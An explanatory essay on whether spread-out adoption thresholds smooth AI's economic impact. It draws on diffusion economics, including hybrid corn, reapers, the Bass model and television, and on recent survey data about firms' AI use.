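# Whether differences in adoption thresholds smooth the economic impact of AI

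## Adoption thresholds and what counts as an abrupt effect

Economists who study how technologies spread often attribute delays in adoption to differences between firms' adoption thresholds, the points at which switching becomes profitable. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep getting better and cheaper, so the gaps between these thresholds affect whether AI's economic impact builds up over years or arrives within months.

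In a hypothetical example, a software company gives its programmers an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, and a programmer reviews everything the agent writes before it goes into the product. An airline wants to use the same agent to rebook passengers and pay refunds without employee review. Each task the agent gets right saves either firm 10 dollars of staff time. At the software company, checking costs 4 dollars per task, and a failure costs another 5 dollars because the programmer has to start again. The airline would spend 2 dollars per task on running the agent and nothing on checking, but a wrong refund or stranded passenger would cost it 190 dollars on average.

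*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) contains a formula for the net value of handing a task to an agent: the chance of success times the value of success, minus the chance of failure times the cost of failure, minus the cost of time and handling. Setting that net value to zero gives the success rate at which a firm breaks even:

R* = (C + k) / (V + C)

Here V is the value of a success, C the cost of a failure and k the cost per task of checking and running the agent. The software company breaks even at a success rate of (5 + 4) / (10 + 5), or 60%, and the airline at (190 + 2) / (10 + 190), or 96%. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks earns the software company an average of $4.50 a task and loses the airline $12.

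Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues make the same distinction in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it works alone. The unpredictability matters because if the airline could tell in advance which requests the agent would get wrong, it could send those to its staff and switch at a much lower overall success rate. The two firms may also be waiting for different improvements. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability, which includes getting the same result when a request is repeated or reworded, improved only a little.

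### Thresholds, drivers and the ceiling

The 60% and the 96% are the two firms' thresholds. A *threshold* is the level of AI capability, price or peer adoption (the share of other firms already using AI) at which a firm or task switches to AI. The *driver*, x, is the quantity that moves past the thresholds over time. In the example it is the agent's success rate; elsewhere it might be a falling price. The *threshold distribution* is how the thresholds of all firms or tasks are spread along the driver's scale. F(x) is the share with a threshold at or below x, and f(x), the density, is how concentrated the thresholds are around x.

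Some direct evidence suggests that required accuracy differs between tasks. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, surveyed 3,778 people about 461 tasks that depend on visual judgment, such as inspecting a vehicle. They asked how often workers now make mistakes at each task and assumed that an AI system must be as accurate. This is a reasonable proxy, though a firm may well tolerate errors from an employee that it would not accept from a machine. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, asked people directly how important accuracy is to them. Of 170 respondents in September 2024, 24.1% called it extremely important in AI tools they use at work, against 8.8% for tools in private life. The sample is small and the answers are opinions rather than purchases, but they suggest that one person can have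 different thresholds for different uses.

Some firms and tasks have thresholds that the driver will never reach, so adoption has a *ceiling*, the share of firms, people or tasks that will eventually adopt. In *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, the ceiling is the share of tasks, by volume, on which the agent ends up better than the existing method. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a model of rapid AI adoption, has a ceiling because some tasks require physical manipulation, social judgment, novel creativity or legally mandated human involvement. The *10–90 time* is the time adoption takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. If 60% of firms will eventually adopt, it is the time from 6% of firms adopting to 54%.

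### The adoption identity

If every firm switches when the driver reaches its threshold, then the share of adopters at time t is simply the share of thresholds that the driver has already passed:

A(t) = F(x(t))

The speed of adoption follows by the chain rule:

dA/dt = f(x) · dx/dt

Adoption can thus be fast either because the thresholds lie close together around the driver's present level, which makes f(x) large, or because the driver is moving quickly. The table shows this for thresholds that follow a normal distribution, with a ceiling of 100%. The 10–90 time is then 2.56 times the standard deviation of the thresholds, divided by the speed of the driver.

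| Standard deviation of thresholds (units of x) | Speed of driver (units a year) | 10–90 time | Fastest monthly gain in adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12.8 years | 0.7 points |
| 1 | 2 | 15 months | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 20 | 15 months | 6.6 points |
| 1 | 20 | under 7 weeks | 60 points |

The second and third rows produce the same adoption curve, so it is impossible to tell from the curve alone whether the thresholds were bunched or the driver was fast. Telling these apart requires separate measurements of the thresholds or the driver.

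The identity also shows that how close together thresholds are depends on the scale. Suppose a firm holds its AI agent to an industrial safety standard that Rabanser and colleagues cite, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Measured by success rate, this firm's threshold (99.999%) is four percentage points from the airline's (96%), and the software company's (60%) is far below both. But if the agent's failure rate halves every year, getting from the software company's tolerance of 40% failures to the airline's 4% takes 3.3 years, and getting from there to 0.001% takes another 12. Measured in time, the airline's threshold is much closer to the software company's than to the strict firm's. Changing the scale alters f(x) and dx/dt in opposite proportions and leaves their product unchanged, so the 10–90 time is a safer measure of speed than the spread of thresholds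 alone.

The identity holds almost by definition, but it relies on simplifying assumptions, one of which is that thresholds stay fixed. Historians of farming used to assume a farm size below which a mechanical reaper did not pay, but Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found that surprisingly many early buyers had small farms, because farmers could trade reaper services in local markets and cooperative exchanges. AI thresholds may shift in a similar way. Li and colleagues estimate that when each firm bears the development cost alone, the tasks worth automating account for about 11% of the pay for tasks exposed to computer vision, and that this share rises sharply when one service spreads the cost over every firm that does the task. A new way of selling AI could therefore lower many thresholds at once, even if its capabilities did not improve.

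Another assumption is that a single number can represent the driver. According to *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), the same tool can be valuable for one pairing of worker and job and irrelevant for another, so a general rise in "capability" may move x past some thresholds and do nothing for others. If thresholds are fixed and the driver only rises, adoption cannot fall. Yet Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work at 11% in November 2025, down one percentage point. The drop could be survey noise, or it could reflect firms that tried AI and gave it up, in which case their first use was an experiment rather than the crossing of a threshold.

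### Jumps and steep rises

Under the identity, adoption can jump, or change instantly, in only two ways. Many firms may share exactly the same threshold, so that F has a step. Or the driver x may move by a step, as when a developer halves its price overnight. If firms respond at once, adoption then rises by F(new x) − F(old x). In every other case adoption rises continuously, though it can rise steeply. In the last row of the table, it goes from 10% to 90% in under seven weeks without a jump.

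An effect is *abrupt* here if most of the change happens in a period that is short compared with the time firms, workers and governments need to adjust. A jump is the extreme case, but for a worker who has to retrain, it hardly matters whether the change takes seven weeks or one day. Whether a change is abrupt therefore depends on who has to adjust. If retraining takes two years, a 10–90 time of 15 months is abrupt for the workers concerned, while a firm that only needs to buy a subscription and change a few procedures might have enough time to adjust.

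Ordinary descriptions of abrupt change are looser. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that the share of businesses paying for AI "jumped" after ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and has risen steadily since, to more than half in September 2026. "Jumped" here could mean a rise over a week or over a year.

Survey methods can also hide jumps in adoption or create false ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the Bureau's fortnightly figures on AI use as an average of the latest six surveys, which would spread a one-day jump over nearly three months. The chart's lines for firms of different sizes reach between 7% and 13% in September 2025, then restart at a higher level in February 2026, because the Bureau had broadened its question from AI in producing goods or services to AI in any business function. That gap could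 appear even if no firm changed its behaviour.

### Four quantities that need not move together

"The impact of AI" can refer to at least four quantities: AI capability, the share of potential users who have adopted it, the depth of use (how much of its work an adopter gives to AI), and output or employment. One of these can change smoothly while the next changes abruptly.

The share of adopters may not rise at the same pace as AI's capability, because it depends on how many adoption thresholds each advance passes. Steady progress produces abrupt adoption where many thresholds are close together, and a sudden advance produces only a small increase in adoption if it passes few of them. Total adoption can also grow smoothly while workers in one industry face an abrupt change. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) shows adoption among these large listed American companies more than quadrupling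 from 5% in 2022, with very fast growth in the technology sector and slow but accelerating growth elsewhere.

In Li and colleagues' model, a firm chooses how much of a task to automate. Going from good to near-perfect accuracy costs disproportionately more, so many firms automate only part of the task and keep people for the rest. But a firm must also recover a fixed development cost, and it automates nothing if it can't. Crossing that threshold can therefore take a task from no automation to a good deal of it at once. Adoption and the range of uses can also grow at different rates, as they did with the farm tractor. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* describes how tractors spread rapidly in a few narrow applications, but their reach stayed limited until the machines became more general.

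The share of firms using AI is currently far ahead of how deeply they use it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). They found that 69% of firms use AI, that the executives use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and that nine in ten report no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. An August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme found a similar gap (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). About 86% of these businesses use AI, but only 18% of the users have fully integrated it into their core operations, and 84% of users report no change in their workforce. Alumni of such a programme are hardly typical small businesses, so the gap between use and full integration is more informative than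 the 86%.

Output can rise smoothly even when adoption jumps. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) models a user who cannot tell beforehand which tasks the AI will get wrong. This user adopts only when a reliability ratio R reaches 1, and the average net return per task is then 1 − 1/R. If all users are identical, they all adopt at once when R reaches 1, but their net return at that point is zero. It grows to 0.2 when R is 1.25 and to 0.5 when R is 2. The first gains from switching are small because a firm at its threshold is by definition indifferent between adopting and not adopting.

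Employment can change abruptly even when profit does not. When the agent's success rate reaches 96%, the airline's savings on staff time equal the cost of failures and of running the agent, so adopting it leaves profit unchanged. But the employees who used to handle the refunds lose that work.

AI forecasters disagree about how adoption thresholds are distributed, f(x), and how quickly AI improves, dx/dt. Some expect many different thresholds to average out into an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then slows as it nears its ceiling. Others expect one general technology, improving quickly at almost everything, to cross most of the thresholds together.

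## Lasting differences between adopters: hybrid corn and the threshold model

The standard example of an S-curve in economics is the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers in the 1930s and 1940s. Hybrid seed, made by crossing inbred lines of corn, yields more than the older "open-pollinated" seed that farmers saved from their own harvests. The advantage fades if a farmer replants grain from a hybrid crop, so switching meant buying fresh seed every year. In Iowa, in the heart of the Corn Belt, hybrids' share of corn acreage rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940.

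### S-curves for 31 states

In his doctoral thesis, *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) tried to explain why farmers switched sooner and faster in some places than in others. He used the US Department of Agriculture's yearly estimates of the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in 31 states and 132 smaller crop reporting districts. He fitted a logistic curve to the data for each area. This is a symmetrical S-curve whose growth is proportional both to the share already reached and to the distance left to the ceiling. He chose the ceiling by eye, trying different values until the data formed a straight line on special graph paper. He then estimated the curve's other parameters by least squares, leaving out years in which adoption was below about 5% or above about 95% of the ceiling.

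This reduced each place's history to a ceiling, an origin (the date at which hybrids reached 10% of that ceiling) and a slope (how fast adoption then rose). The table gives his estimates for five states. The 10–90 time, the time adoption took to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, is 4.39 divided by the slope.

| State | Origin | Slope | Ceiling | 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 years |
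| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 years |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 80% | 12.9 years |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 years |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 years |

The fits look excellent, with an r² between 0.89 and 0.99 for every state. Griliches advised treating these values with caution because they measure the fit to transformed data, which gives less weight to errors in the middle of the curve. The department estimated the shares from postal questionnaires that about 70% of farmers did not return, and it told its statisticians, "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." Griliches read their correspondence and concluded that these adjustments had not mattered much, since the figures were still full of irregularities. But smoothing would tend to remove any sudden jump in adoption, so the corn data are better evidence about how long adoption took than about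 whether it jumped.

Profitability explained much of the difference between places. The date adoption began in each area depended mostly on the seed companies. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each climate and soil, and the companies went first to areas with a lot of corn per square mile. When Griliches grouped districts by the year in which they reached 10% adoption, the correlation between that year and the density of corn growing was −0.82. Southern farmers had no satisfactory hybrids until the mid-1940s, so their late start is weak evidence of how willing they were to switch.

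The slopes depended on how much farmers gained from hybrids. Plant breeders believed that hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so a farmer with good land gained more bushels per acre than one with poor land. Average corn acreage per farm and average yield before hybrids together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in slopes between states. At a given acreage, a state with pre-hybrid yields 10% higher had a slope about 6.5% steeper. The same two measures accounted for 71% of the variation in state ceilings. In poor corn areas, many farmers grew corn only to feed their families and a few animals and had little use for a bigger crop.

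Griliches attributed the remaining delay to imperfect knowledge. He argued that people take time to realise that something better has arrived, and that they notice a large gain sooner than a small one. On this account, farmers in good corn areas who had not yet switched were losing money by waiting.

His figures also show that a curve is longer when it combines places that start at different times. In the three northern districts of Missouri, the slopes imply 10–90 times of under four years. For Missouri as a whole the figure is 7.7 years, partly because districts further south started later and moved more slowly. The national curve is longer still, with hybrids rising from 0.1% of the country's corn acreage in 1933 to 96.3% in 1960.

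A logistic curve fitted to dates makes adoption depend only on time. Four decades later, Griliches (1998) wrote in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* that he had not been "entirely happy" with this. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a model in which adoption depended directly on profitability, which rose as hybrids improved and seed became cheaper. According to the thesis, he abandoned it after trying to explain each year's change in adoption by changes in corn prices, seed prices and yields. The upward trend was so strong that these variables explained nothing significant beyond it. This is what one would expect if profitability rose steadily, because profitability and time would then be almost the same variable.

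The economist Willard Cochrane had argued that farm technology "jumps" in response to higher prices. Griliches replied that short-run changes in prices and incomes hardly affect the adoption of a highly profitable technology. Even for tractors, which were far more expensive than seed, only the worst years of the Depression, 1932 to 1934, caused a small, visible disturbance in the adoption curve.

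### Whether the 1936 drought hastened adoption

Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes the assumption that hybrids were profitable from the start. Griliches had relied on a yield advantage of 15 to 20%. But when volunteer farmers in Iowa planted hybrid and non-hybrid seed in adjacent fields between 1926 and 1933, the hybrids yielded on average only 9.3% more. That was fewer than four extra bushels an acre on a typical Iowa farm and about six on the best-run farms. Hybrid seed cost about $3 an acre during the Depression, and corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so a farmer would have needed more than nine extra bushels an acre to cover the cost of the seed.

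The result depends heavily on the price of corn. At the 80 to 85 cents a bushel that corn had fetched in the late 1920s, fewer than four extra bushels would pay for $3 of seed, so typical farms would roughly break even and the best-run farms would profit. The result also depends on the period. In the Iowa trials of 1937 to 1939, the hybrids' average advantage was 16.1%, within Griliches's range. His estimate that hybrids returned 300 to 1,000% on the extra cost of seed came from Kansas, where his data begin in 1940. So both economists could be right about the years they studied.

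If hybrids were not profitable in the early 1930s, something else must explain why some farmers planted them, and Sutch attributes much of that early planting to marketing. Henry A. Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company, became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933 and used the department's publications to promote hybrid corn. His company's salesmen gave reluctant farmers free seed for half of their land in return for half of the extra crop. A farmer who accepted paid nothing if the seed failed, so the offer lowered his threshold without any change in the seed.

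During the droughts of 1934 and 1936, Iowa farmers left 30 to 40% of their planted corn unharvested. Hybrids had their biggest relative advantage where the weather was worst. The president of one seed company recalled that in many parts of Iowa in 1936, hybrids yielded about twice as much as other corn. Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought*, argues that the drought led farmers to switch sooner than they would have otherwise. Higher sales in 1937 and 1938 then paid for research into better hybrids, which won over farmers who had not switched in response to the drought.

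This would be an early case of bunching, since a single summer changed the calculation for many farmers. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. According to Sutch, hybrids gained 21.2 percentage points of Iowa's corn acreage in 1937. Griliches's fitted curve for Iowa rises by about 17 points that year and 24 the next, so a gain of 21 points is close to what a smooth four-year S-curve would produce. This is a rough check, because he fitted the curve to data that include those years. Indiana, which lay largely outside the severe drought, gained 17.4 points. The reported gain of 18.3 points in Ohio is hard to reconcile with the same paper's statement that Ohio first reached 10% in 1939.

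Sutch also acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of the drought from that of the department's 1936 yearbook. Wallace devoted the yearbook to plant and animal breeding, and it advertised the yields of hybrid corn. The drought probably sped up adoption, but even in Iowa it took about four years for adoption to rise from 10% to 90%.

### Farmers who were right to wait

Sutch's arithmetic suggests that some farmers may also have adopted slowly because hybrid seed would have lost them money. With seed at $3 an acre, a farmer who gained six bushels an acre broke even when corn sold for 50 cents a bushel, while a farmer who gained fewer than four needed more than 75 cents. At 60 cents, the first would have been right to buy hybrid seed and the second right to refuse it, even if both knew exactly what it could do.

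David (2003) makes this argument in general form in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*. To get the most from hybrid corn, a farmer needed fertiliser and tanks to hold it, more water, better weed control, and enough cash to buy new seed after a failed harvest. Farms differed in acreage, access to bank loans, family labour and their operators' education.

The rural sociologists Ryan and Gross had interviewed Iowa farmers for an influential 1943 study and described a complicated mix of practical and personal reasons for adopting hybrids. When other rural sociologists accused Griliches of ignoring such reasons, he answered that those reasons also affected profitability. David points out that this answer undermines the idea that hybrids were equally profitable for everyone. If profitability depended on a farmer's circumstances, there could be "rational non-adopters", who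 would switch only when those circumstances or the technology changed, not when they learned more about hybrid corn.

David had first developed this view in the 1960s while studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that saved labour at harvest time in the Midwest before the Civil War. A farmer had to buy a whole machine however little grain he grew, so the reaper paid only above a certain acreage, and farmers with the most grain bought first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reaper costs $24 a year to own and saves 60 cents in harvest wages per acre. It pays on farms with more than 40 acres of grain. If wages rise and the saving reaches 80 cents, the break-even point falls to 30 acres, and farmers with between 30 and 40 acres buy one too. In David's account, the break-even acreage fell because harvest wages rose relative to the cost of the machine and because Cyrus McCormick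 improved the design, which he patented in 1845.

This is the threshold model. It is the adoption identity with a driver that falls, the break-even acreage z*, so the adopters are the farms above it:

D = 1 − F(z*)

David calls the resulting curve a "moving equilibrium". At every date, each farmer makes the best choice for his own farm, and adoption rises because the best choice changes for one farm after another. Economists often call the threshold model the probit model, because normally distributed thresholds give the same cumulative normal curve that probit regressions use.

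Griliches considered the cumulative normal curve for his corn data but chose the logistic because it was simpler to fit and the two were almost the same over the usual range. A good logistic fit is therefore no evidence against permanent differences between farmers. David shows that the threshold model can produce an exact logistic curve if farm sizes follow a particular bell-shaped distribution (the log-logistic) and the break-even size falls by a constant percentage each year. The slope of the curve is then the rate of that fall multiplied by a number that is larger when farms are more alike in size. He concludes that in this model the slope alone does not show how profitable the technology is.

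That does not explain Griliches's finding that adoption curves were steeper where hybrids were more profitable. The threshold model would reproduce this finding only if farms in good corn areas were more alike, or if the seed sold there improved faster. Neither is implausible, but each would have to be measured.

### How long the differences make adoption take

The factor of 2.56 in the 10–90 time comes from the shape of the normal distribution. Adoption reaches 10% of its ceiling when the driver is still 1.28 standard deviations short of the middle threshold, and 90% when it is 1.28 beyond. For a technology that is getting cheaper, it helps to measure the thresholds in logarithms, so that equal distances mean equal percentage changes in cost. If their standard deviation is σ and the logarithm of the cost falls by g a year, the journey from 10% to 90% takes

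T = 2.56σ / g

years. With σ = 1, a firm at the 90% point needs a cost 13 times lower than a firm at the 10% point. If g is 0.3, which means that the cost falls by 26% a year, adoption takes 8.5 years to go from 10% to 90%. Hybrid seed fell in price at roughly this pace, from $52 a bushel in 1924 to about $6 during the Depression. If g is 2.3, which is a tenfold fall every year, the same firms with the same thresholds take 1.1 years.

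| σ | Cost at the 10% point ÷ cost at the 90% point | Cost falls 26% a year | Cost halves every year | Cost falls tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 years | 1.8 years | 7 months |
| 1 | 13 | 8.5 years | 3.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 | 170 | 17 years | 7.4 years | 2.2 years |

The spread of thresholds keeps all of these curves smooth, but adoption can still be fast. With σ = 1 and a tenfold fall in cost each year, adoption grows by nearly 8 percentage points a month at its fastest, and the growth rate changes little from one month to the next.

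An adoption curve alone cannot show whether adopters had similar thresholds or the driver changed quickly. Iowa's four-year rise in adoption could come from farms whose thresholds differed by a factor of about 3 while the cost of switching fell by 26% a year. It could equally come from thresholds that differed by a factor of 10,000 while the cost fell tenfold each year. We can dismiss the second possibility as absurd for corn only because we know something about farms and seed prices.

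A spread of thresholds does limit the effect of a sudden change in the driver. If σ = 1 and the cost halves overnight, at most 27% of eventual adopters switch at once, because the rest have either already switched or still find the technology too expensive. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 51%.

### When the differences shrink

Suppose a third of the farms in the reaper example have exactly 40 acres of grain because the land was sold in standard lots. None of them wants a reaper while the break-even acreage falls from 60 to 41, but they all want one when it reaches 40, so adoption jumps even though the break-even point fell smoothly. David notes that if all firms were identical, they would choose the same adoption date, and any observed adoption curve would reflect only how fast suppliers could deliver. Adoption can also be abrupt when thresholds are only nearly equal. With σ = 0.05 and a cost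 that falls by 26% a year, adoption rises from 10% to 90% in five months.

Sharing can bring adoption thresholds closer together. David's reaper model assumes that each farmer needs his own machine, which he justifies by saying that reapers were hard to rent at the time. But Olmstead and Rhode found a trade in reaper services, which weakens this assumption. A reaper would not pay for a farmer with 12 acres, but it would pay for four such neighbours who shared it across their 48 acres. If a contractor charges everyone the same price per acre, farm size hardly matters. The lasting difference that was supposed to spread adoption over many years then disappears, leaving only the other differences between farms.

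Expectations can also move many thresholds together. David describes a model that he built with Trond Olsen in the 1980s, in which firms buy a durable machine whose price is falling. A firm that buys today gives up the chance to buy more cheaply later, so it should wait until the machine's yearly benefit covers both the interest on the price and the yearly fall in the price. At an interest rate of 5%, a $1,000 machine with a constant price is worth buying once it brings in $50 a year. If the price is falling at a rate of 30% a year, the machine has to bring in $350.

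Every firm's requirement is then seven times higher, which delays each purchase by about six and a half years, the time the price takes to fall sevenfold. The 10–90 time stays the same because the delay is equal for all firms. But a slowdown in technical progress could cause a burst of adoption. If the price unexpectedly stopped falling for good, the requirement would drop from $350 to $50, and every firm between those two levels would want to buy immediately. With σ = 1, that could be as many as two-thirds of the eventual adopters.

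Firms that rent AI by the month have less reason to wait, since they can benefit from the next price cut without having wasted money on older equipment. They still have reason to delay one-time spending they cannot recover, such as the cost of rebuilding their software and procedures around a particular AI system.

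## Spread by contact: the logistic and Bass curves

Adoption can follow an S-curve even when all adopters are alike. Hall and Khan (2003) describe a model in which each consumer learns about a technology from a neighbour. Consumers can have the same tastes and the price can stay constant. Adoption starts slowly because few neighbours have the technology, speeds up as users multiply, and slows once most people have adopted it. Economists call this the epidemic or contagion model.

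### The logistic curve from chance meetings

Griliches did not derive his logistic curves from farmers' behavior. Mansfield (1961) offered a derivation in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*. He studied how quickly firms adopted twelve innovations in four industries, which Stokey (2018) lists as bituminous coal, iron and steel, brewing, and railroads. In David's reconstruction of the argument, firms delay adopting an innovation only because they lack information, which they get by word of mouth from firms that already use it.

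Let A be the share of eventual adopters that have already adopted. If firms meet at random, the chance that a meeting brings together a user and a non-user is proportional to A(1 − A). Adoption then grows at the rate

dA/dt = nA(1 − A)

where n measures how often firms meet and how often a meeting persuades the non-user. Dividing both sides by A(1 − A) shows that the logarithm of the odds, A/(1 − A), rises by n every year. Starting from a share A₀, the solution is the logistic curve:

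A(t) = 1 / (1 + [(1 − A₀)/A₀] · e^(−nt))

Going from 10% to 90% adoption raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so the 10–90 time is 4.39/n. This formula converted Griliches's slopes into years.

Suppose there are 1,000 identical firms, and each non-user talks to one randomly chosen firm a month. If that firm is a user, the non-user has a one in twelve chance of adopting. Then n is 1 a year, close to Griliches's slope of 1.02 for Iowa. About 21 firms adopt each month when there are 500 users, but fewer than one does when there are only 10 users or only 10 non-users left. Adoption takes 4.4 years to rise from 10% to 90%, even though every firm would have profited from adopting on the first day.

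Mansfield, like Griliches, expected n to be larger for more profitable innovations. But Mansfield's cases are poorly suited to isolating the effect of word of mouth. According to Stokey, all but one of the twelve innovations required investment in heavy equipment, and a steelmaker that knows all about a better rolling mill may still want to wear out its old one first.

The equation also cannot explain how adoption begins, because with no users there is nobody to learn from. David points out that it omits firms that search for information themselves, and suppliers and government advisers who broadcast it.

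### Adding outside influence: the Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass added a source of adoption that does not depend on existing users:

dA/dt = (p + qA)(1 − A)

The term in the first bracket is the rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so. The *coefficient of innovation*, p, covers influences from outside the group of users, such as advertising. The *coefficient of imitation*, q, covers the influence of existing users, which grows with their number. Both are yearly rates that apply to everyone who has not yet adopted, although Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Time and Space*, describe them as fractions of the population. The equation becomes the logistic when p = 0. If q = 0, adoption is fastest at the start and slows from then on, so the curve is not S-shaped.

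Separating the variables and integrating from A = 0 gives

(p + qA) / (1 − A) = p · e^((p + q)t)

which rearranges to

A(t) = (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) · e^(−(p + q)t))

New adoption peaks where the derivative of (p + qA)(1 − A) with respect to A is zero, at A = 1/2 − p/(2q). Putting this share into the integrated equation gives the date of the peak:

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

If q is no larger than p, the peak comes at launch.

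Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, tested the model on sales of eleven long-lasting household goods. He reported that it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well, and used it to forecast sales of colour televisions. Marketing researchers have since fitted it to many other products and countries. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of lecture notes, puts the average p between 0.0007 and 0.03 a year and the average q between 0.38 and 0.53.

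These ranges imply slow adoption by the standards of software. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, sales peak 6.2 years after launch, and adoption takes 9.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adopters. With p = 0.0007 and q = 0.53, sales peak after 12.5 years, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes 8.3 years. A low p mostly delays the start of the rise, while q largely determines its steepness.

Bass estimated p at 0.0279 and q at 0.25 for black-and-white television, which went on sale in the United States in 1946. With these values, purchases peak ln(q/p)/(p + q) = ln(8.96)/0.2779 = 7.9 years after launch, around the start of 1954. In the model, 44% of eventual buyers have a set by then, and another 7.7% are buying each year. About four-fifths of those purchases come from imitation, since qA is then 0.111 and p only 0.028.

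The split between buyers who imitate others and buyers who don't depends entirely on the model, because Bass's sales figures do not record why anyone bought a television. Kandler and Steele note that the curves are fitted without independent data on how strongly buyers imitate each other. They also report a second fit of the model to television sales, by Bayus, with p = 0.0159 and q = 0.39. It puts the peak at 7.9 years, as Bass's fit does, but its ratio of q to p is nearly three times as high.

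### The same curve without any contact

Kandler and Steele then tried to reproduce the television curve with a threshold model in which families don't influence one another. Families differ only in income, and each buys a set when the price falls to one-eleventh of its annual income. The launch price was $1,283, and it fell by about 12% a year relative to average income. They used an estimated income distribution for 1960. The last column of the table shows the threshold curve calculated from these inputs.

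| Years after launch | Contact model, Bass's estimates | Contact model, Bayus's estimates | Income thresholds, no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 5% | 13% |
| 5 | 23% | 21% | 34% |
| 8 | 45% | 49% | 57% |
| 10 | 60% | 69% | 71% |
| 15 | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| 20 | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| 10–90 time | 13.5 years | 10.1 years | 13.2 years |

After ten years the threshold curve is closer to Bayus's contact curve than the two contact curves are to each other. The largest disagreement is at the start, when the threshold model has too many rich families buying at once. Kandler and Steele improved the fit by adding contact, which delays those early purchases.

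The dates depend on the assumption that families were willing to spend one-eleventh of their income. If they had been willing to spend twice that share, the whole curve would have come about five years earlier. The 10–90 time would have been the same, because it depends only on how unequal incomes are and how fast the price falls. So the agreement on the 10–90 time, 13.2 years against Bass's 13.5, is better evidence for the threshold model than the agreement on dates. But this is only one product, and Bayus's fit gives 10.1 years.

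David's log-logistic example makes the same point in theory, since a steadily falling break-even size produces an exact logistic curve. He also describes how a logistic curve can arise without any firm learning anything or changing its methods. Suppose the output of firms using a new technique grows by 20% a year because their costs are lower, while the output of all other firms shrinks by 10%. The odds that a unit of output comes from the new technique then rise by a third every year, so the technique's share of output follows a logistic curve with a 10–90 time of 15 years.

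An S-curve therefore proves neither that adopters differ nor that they talk to each other. Young (2006) suggests in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* that the pattern of acceleration early in the curve can help tell the mechanisms apart. Cabral proposes in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe* looking at how much each adopter uses the product. If adopters differ, the heaviest users adopt first, so average use falls as lighter users join. If news spreads at random, the adopters at any date are a representative sample, so average use stays constant. Both predictions assume that the product's value does not depend on how many others have it. This test would be hard to apply to AI because the product keeps improving, so average use could rise even if each new adopter needed it less than the one before.

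### Reasons to prefer one model or the other

If firms are waiting for information, a government can speed up adoption with publicity and demonstration projects. David argues that threshold models cast doubt on such programmes, because his "rational non-adopters" would lose money by switching no matter how much they heard about the technology.

Defenders of the contact model can reply that an economist can reproduce almost any adoption curve by choosing a suitable distribution of thresholds and a suitable path for costs. David conceded this in a 1969 paper that Cabral quotes, and he concluded that researchers should measure the distribution directly. The television example partly follows this advice, since the incomes and prices come from other data, but the share of income that families would spend does not.

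Griliches took a middle position late in his life. In an interview that David quotes, he said that much of the economy is far from the frontier of knowledge, partly because new methods are not profitable at existing costs and partly because they are new and firms are still adopting them. This seems right, and it means the balance between the two causes can differ between technologies.

### When news travels in days

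Kandler and Steele combine the two causes by multiplication. If Y is the share of people who want the product because they have heard about it, and F is the share who can afford it, the share of adopters is

X = Y · F

If 80% of potential adopters want a product and 50% can afford it, the formula gives 40% adoption, assuming that wanting and affording are independent. They may not be for AI, because the firms with the most to gain are probably also the first to look into it. Adoption would then be higher than multiplying the two shares suggests. Either way, the slower process determines how fast adoption grows. In one of Kandler and Steele's simulations, the price falls slowly while desire for the product spreads quickly, and the combined curve ends up following affordability alone.

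AI is close to this case. Developers announce a new model online, and many firms can read about it and try it the same day. If each non-user in the example of 1,000 firms talked to one firm a week and every conversation with a user persuaded it, n would be 52 and the 10–90 time would be about a month. Yet 31% of the firms in Yotzov and colleagues' 2026 survey were not using AI, though they had very likely heard of it.

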